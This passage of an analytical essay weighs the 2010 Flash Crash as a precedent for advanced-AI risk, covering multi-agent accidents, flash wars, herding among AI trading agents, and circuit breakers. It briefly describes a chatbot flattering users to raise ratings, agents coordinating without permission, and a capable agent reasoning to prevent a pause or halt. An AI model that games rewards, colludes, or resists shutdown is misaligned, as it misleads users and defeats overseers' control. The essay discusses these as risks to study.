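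The pause itself has to be safe. A stock market can usually close for 15 minutes without much damage, but investors who need cash or want to hedge can't trade during that time, and the fear of this drives the magnet effect. Price bands reduce the problem because investors can keep trading within them.

Much then depends on how ready people and programs are for the reopening. South Korea follows its 20-minute halt with a ten-minute single-price auction, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). Since October 2020, CME Group has reopened its index futures five minutes before shares resume trading after a market-wide halt, so that share traders have a price to go by. Practice also seems to help. Shares reopened fastest after the last of the four halts in March 2020, and the Working Group attributed this partly to what traders had learned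 from the first three.

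## How well does the Flash Crash stand for the risks of advanced AI?

The Flash Crash is a real example of one danger from AI, that many automated systems can together produce an accident none of their owners wanted. More capable systems could do the same. The crash is much weaker evidence about Bostrom's main concern, a single very capable system that pursues a goal nobody intended.

### Two kinds of danger

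The two dangers need different remedies. In an accident among many systems, each program may do what its owner asked, and the harm comes from how the programs affect one another. Testing each program alone may find nothing wrong, so the remedy is to change how they interact. If a single system has the wrong goal, the fault is in that system, and making it more capable increases the danger.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. The crash is its opening example of "diffusion of responsibility", where no single group is primarily responsible for the technology that does the harm. The crash fits this category only roughly, since in the official account one company's automated sale set off the fall, and somebody there chose the program's settings. The paper's claim that humans stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage is only partly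 right, because people cancelled the worst trades but did not cause prices to recover.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) is more careful, treating interactions between trading programs as a partial cause of the crash and noting that each program was working as intended. Schneier on Security's *Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom* (2025) extends the idea to millions or billions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for someone with little supervision.

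*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents the crash as a precedent for a gradual loss of human control. The comparison is right about timing, because firms took years to automate trading and the collapse took minutes. But people soon regained control of the market. The exchange's trading halt worked as designed, and regulators had new rules in place by June 2010.

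The two dangers could also combine. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) suggests that AI agents might deliberately trigger instability if they could gain from it. The closest parallel in the crash is Sarao's spoofing, but a person planned it, and it probably had little effect on prices. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported on OpenAI agents that had coordinated without permission. That failure differed from the crash because the agents pursued a shared aim.

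### From trading programs to weapons

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, has compared the crash to war since 2016. That year he wrote *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank. He argued that competing firms keep their programs secret, so nobody can test in advance how the programs will react to one another. A rival that predicts a program's reactions can exploit them. The programs also act so fast that they can do a lot of damage before anyone corrects them.

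Scharre called the military equivalent a "flash war" in Foreign Policy (2018). Two countries' autonomous weapons would respond to each other within fractions of a second, and each response would trigger escalation by the other side. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that armed forces may automate even if they would rather not, because a slower side is at a disadvantage. He thought large-scale machine-speed warfare might be several decades away.

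In Scharre's view, the main difference between the crash and war is that an exchange can pause trading for everyone, while no one can impose a pause on enemies. Very low prices also attract buyers, which works against a crash, but destruction doesn't attract peacemakers in the same way. For both reasons, the crash is too reassuring as a model for war.

The evidence for flash wars is still an analogy. Scharre's military cases include the US Patriot air defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft in its 11 engagements during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Human operators were involved in both mistakes, but also kept them from multiplying. These accidents show that automated weapons can fail in unexpected ways, but neither involved two automated sides provoking each other.

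### Failures with no one in charge

Critch's earlier post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) is about processes that reach the same result whichever participants carry out the steps, and that recover if interrupted. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't much matter who walks in front.

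In Critch's main story, companies automate their management to keep up with competitors. They trade more and more with one another, until people can't follow or stop what the companies are doing. The companies eventually use up resources that people need to live. He retells the story with engineers automated before managers, and then with banks that adapt instead of falling behind. The ending stays the same because competition drives every version. He concludes that giving each system good goals may not be enough, and that people may also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

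Critch's post uses the terms "flash war" and "flash economy" but does not discuss the crash of 6 May 2010. By Critch's definition, the fall in E-Mini prices was not a robust process, since a five-second pause was probably enough to end it. The competition for speed behind it was much more robust. A firm that slowed its programs down would have lost business to faster ones, and high-frequency trading continued after the crash. The episode therefore supports what Critch says about competition, but not the endings he describes, in which nobody can stop the process.

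Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, make the most technical use of the crash. They treat a group of interacting agents as a dynamical system, a set of equations for how things change over time. When agents learn from one another, the rules they follow change along with their actions and surroundings, which allows more kinds of instability than fixed rules do. The agents may keep adapting to each other in cycles, or their behavior may become chaotic, so that a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different outcome.

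The crash is their best-known case of a feedback loop, and they think its speed sets it apart from spirals such as arms races. But it belongs to the simpler kind of feedback loop, with fixed rules, at least for the sell algorithm, whose 9% rule never changed. It therefore can't show what groups of learning agents would do.

Hammond and colleagues write that recent studies have concluded that high-frequency algorithms did not cause the crash but contributed to it. They cite Kirilenko and colleagues for the claim that the algorithms contributed, but that published study is more cautious about cause and effect. They also say these algorithms caused trading volume to jump to almost eight times the previous day's level, which is too simple because high-frequency traders' share of the day's E-Mini trading was lower than usual.

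### Bad software or a fragile market?

An essay excerpted on OODA Loop, a technology and security site, uses flash crashes to argue that a machine can do a lot of damage without being superintelligent if people give it enough power. Its immediate concern is mediocre software that nobody keeps in check. The essay attributes flash crashes to small bugs that are hard to eliminate. This is a poor explanation of the 6 May crash, when the sell algorithm did what its operators had set it to do. It better fits Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost almost $10 million a minute for 45 minutes in August 2012 after a software fault. The essay's main point still holds despite this mistake, and it is consistent with Bostrom's remark that the programs in the crash were not very intelligent.

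Chris Clearfield, a risk consultant, and James Owen Weatherall, a professor at the University of California, Irvine, think the search for a culprit is misguided. In Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* (2015), they compare the market to a sandpile. Most grains stay where they land, but occasionally one that is no different from the others starts an avalanche. They also draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that serious accidents are to be expected in systems that are both complex, so that parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so that trouble spreads before anyone can step in.

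This reading explains why the market was so fragile before the steepest fall, but it goes too far in dismissing the trigger. Clearfield and Weatherall call the sale "large but basically unremarkable" and say that such firms may make dozens or hundreds of similar trades a year. But the sale was the largest of its kind that year.

Perrow's argument applies to AI agents partly because there may be so many of them. Suppose one interaction in a million goes badly wrong, independently of the others. Among three million interactions, the chance of at least one such failure is about 95%. Whether a failure turns into a disaster depends on how tightly the agents are coupled. People can influence that coupling even if they can't foresee the failure.

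### AI agents in markets

Experiments have so far mostly involved simple programs or small groups. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Paes Leme and others on automated bidding in second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A bidder can normally do no better than bid what the item is worth to them. But when the bidders are learning programs, their bids may never settle at those values. Another experiment connected two AI models in a loop, one that describes pictures and one that draws them. The results either stayed stable or drifted, depending on the starting input.

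These results show that learning systems can destabilise one another, but neither involved a crash or a realistic financial market. In early 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaotic behaviour among the most advanced AI systems. Central banks have since started to look for such problems in simulated markets. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that it was working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements. They want to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding, where many traders buy or sell together. In her speech, *Agents of change*, she pointed to Project Logos, which observes agents based on language models in a simulated market, but she gave no results.

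Official concern has grown quickly. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, according to Les Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. By April 2026 the Bank had rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach and said it was testing for herding that could worsen sell-offs, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. In June Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

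The Financial Stability Board, which brings together regulators from major economies, also addressed the problem in June. It warned that financial firms' dependence on a few suppliers of AI models and computing could make the firms behave alike in a downturn, according to The Asian Banker. It has since issued 12 sound practices for firms that adopt AI.

When funds' AI agents share a model, one mistake can make them all sell at once. Suppose 100 funds use AI agents, and each agent has a 5% chance of misreading a piece of news and selling everything. If the mistakes are independent, five funds sell on average, and the chance that 20 or more sell is less than one in a million. If all the agents run on the same model, so that they all make the same mistakes, there is a 5% chance that all 100 sell at once. The average number of sellers is still five, and each fund's chance of selling is still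 5%, so a regulator who examined only one fund would see no difference.

The crash is only a partial precedent for this kind of herding. In the E-Mini, the selling pressure came largely from fundamental traders, not from fast programs selling together. Trading in single shares is a closer parallel, because several firms cut back at about the same time. Breeden also worries that agents' objectives might drift from their original goals. That is nearer to Bostrom's concern, but it has no counterpart in the official account of the crash.

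### Was trading volume a proxy goal?

AI developers often can't measure exactly what they want, so they train a system on something they can measure, known as a proxy. For example, they might reward a chatbot for answers that users rate highly, because those answers are usually helpful. The chatbot may then learn to flatter users, which raises its ratings without making its answers more helpful.

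Volume similarly served as a proxy for liquidity, and on 6 May volume was high while liquidity was low. But the sell algorithm only reacted to volume and was not designed to raise it. A program trained by rewarding it for high volume might learn to get firms to pass the same contracts around in a circle. The wrong goal is so dangerous in a capable system because the system searches for ways to raise the proxy, and the crash contains no example of such a search.

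The sell algorithm's failure may have been an ordinary operator's error. Scharre notes in his CNAS report that the company could have told the program to take account of price and time, but he could not tell whether it failed to do so because of poor training, a confusing design or a simple mistake. The missing instruction was easy to identify afterwards and would have been easy to add. The crash is therefore too reassuring as an example of a proxy goal going wrong, because there may be no short list of instructions that would fix a very capable system's goal.

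In another respect the comparison is too alarming, because a present-day AI agent given the same order could look at the falling price, read the news and ask its owner whether to continue. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, suggested that language models could be trained to be cautious and to weigh the stakes before acting on a missile warning. Scharre was less sure. He said that an officer can make sense of an order to defend himself without starting a war, but he did not know whether AI systems would understand the consequences in the same way.

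### Could a circuit breaker stop AI agents?

Several groups have proposed something like a circuit breaker for AI. Hammond and colleagues suggest that regulators could require interacting systems to pause, or return to an earlier strategy, if their behaviour passes set limits. They also suggest limiting how many agents can interact at once. Breeden asked whether markets need a way to restrict or stop all trading if faulty AI models cause a collapse. A member of an expert group on AI in finance raised the idea of kill switches for consumers' agents, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026). The University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law recommends circuit breakers for military AI.

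These proposals are most practical in financial markets, which already have a measurable trigger and someone with the authority to stop trading. AI agents in general have no equivalent of a share price. A company could cap what its agents spend in an hour, but the cap would not stop thousands of agents from repeating the same false information. There is also no single operator who could stop all the agents. A provider can shut down agents on its own servers, but anyone can run an openly available model on other machines, and Breeden said that such models may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. The crash is therefore too reassuring as an example of AI risk, because the Chicago exchange had control over E-Mini trading.

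A pause also has to be safe. An agent that books holidays can stop for an hour with little harm, but a sudden halt to agents that run payments could itself cause a crisis. Clearfield and Weatherall point out that many trading firms used similar safety checks, and that the crash got worse when these firms decided to stop trading. Kill switches for each agent could have the same effect if they all went off together.

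The crash is too reassuring about advanced AI mainly because the trading programs of 2010 had no model of the people overseeing them and no reason to resist a pause. Investors who expect a trading halt have a reason to sell before it comes, and a capable agent could work out the same thing through ordinary planning. An agent with the wrong goal could have a reason to prevent the halt altogether, because it can't reach its goal while it is switched off.

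Defense One (2015) instead recommends a "human circuit breaker". Its example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged a warning of five American missiles to be a false alarm. But Petrov had minutes to decide, while the E-Mini's final plunge took seconds. Human judgment is valuable when there is time to use it, but Bostrom's case for automatic safeguards is stronger when events move too fast. Critch adds that involving people may not help if they have the wrong orders. In one version of his flash war, officers rather than machines respond to a false alarm, but the war still happens because they have instructions to retaliate.

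### How much could people undo?

Most of the losses on 6 May were on paper and disappeared within half an hour, so the trillion-dollar figure overstates the lasting harm. The crash is also too reassuring as an example of failures that nobody can reverse, such as deaths, stolen secrets or the permanent loss of control that Bostrom fears. An exchange can cancel a trade only because it has a record of both parties and authority over them.

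Even on 6 May, the exchanges undid only part of the damage, because they cancelled only trades at least 60% away from earlier prices. If an investor's stop-loss order had sold a $40 share for $20, the sale stood because the price was only 50% away, although the share might have been back near $40 a few minutes later.
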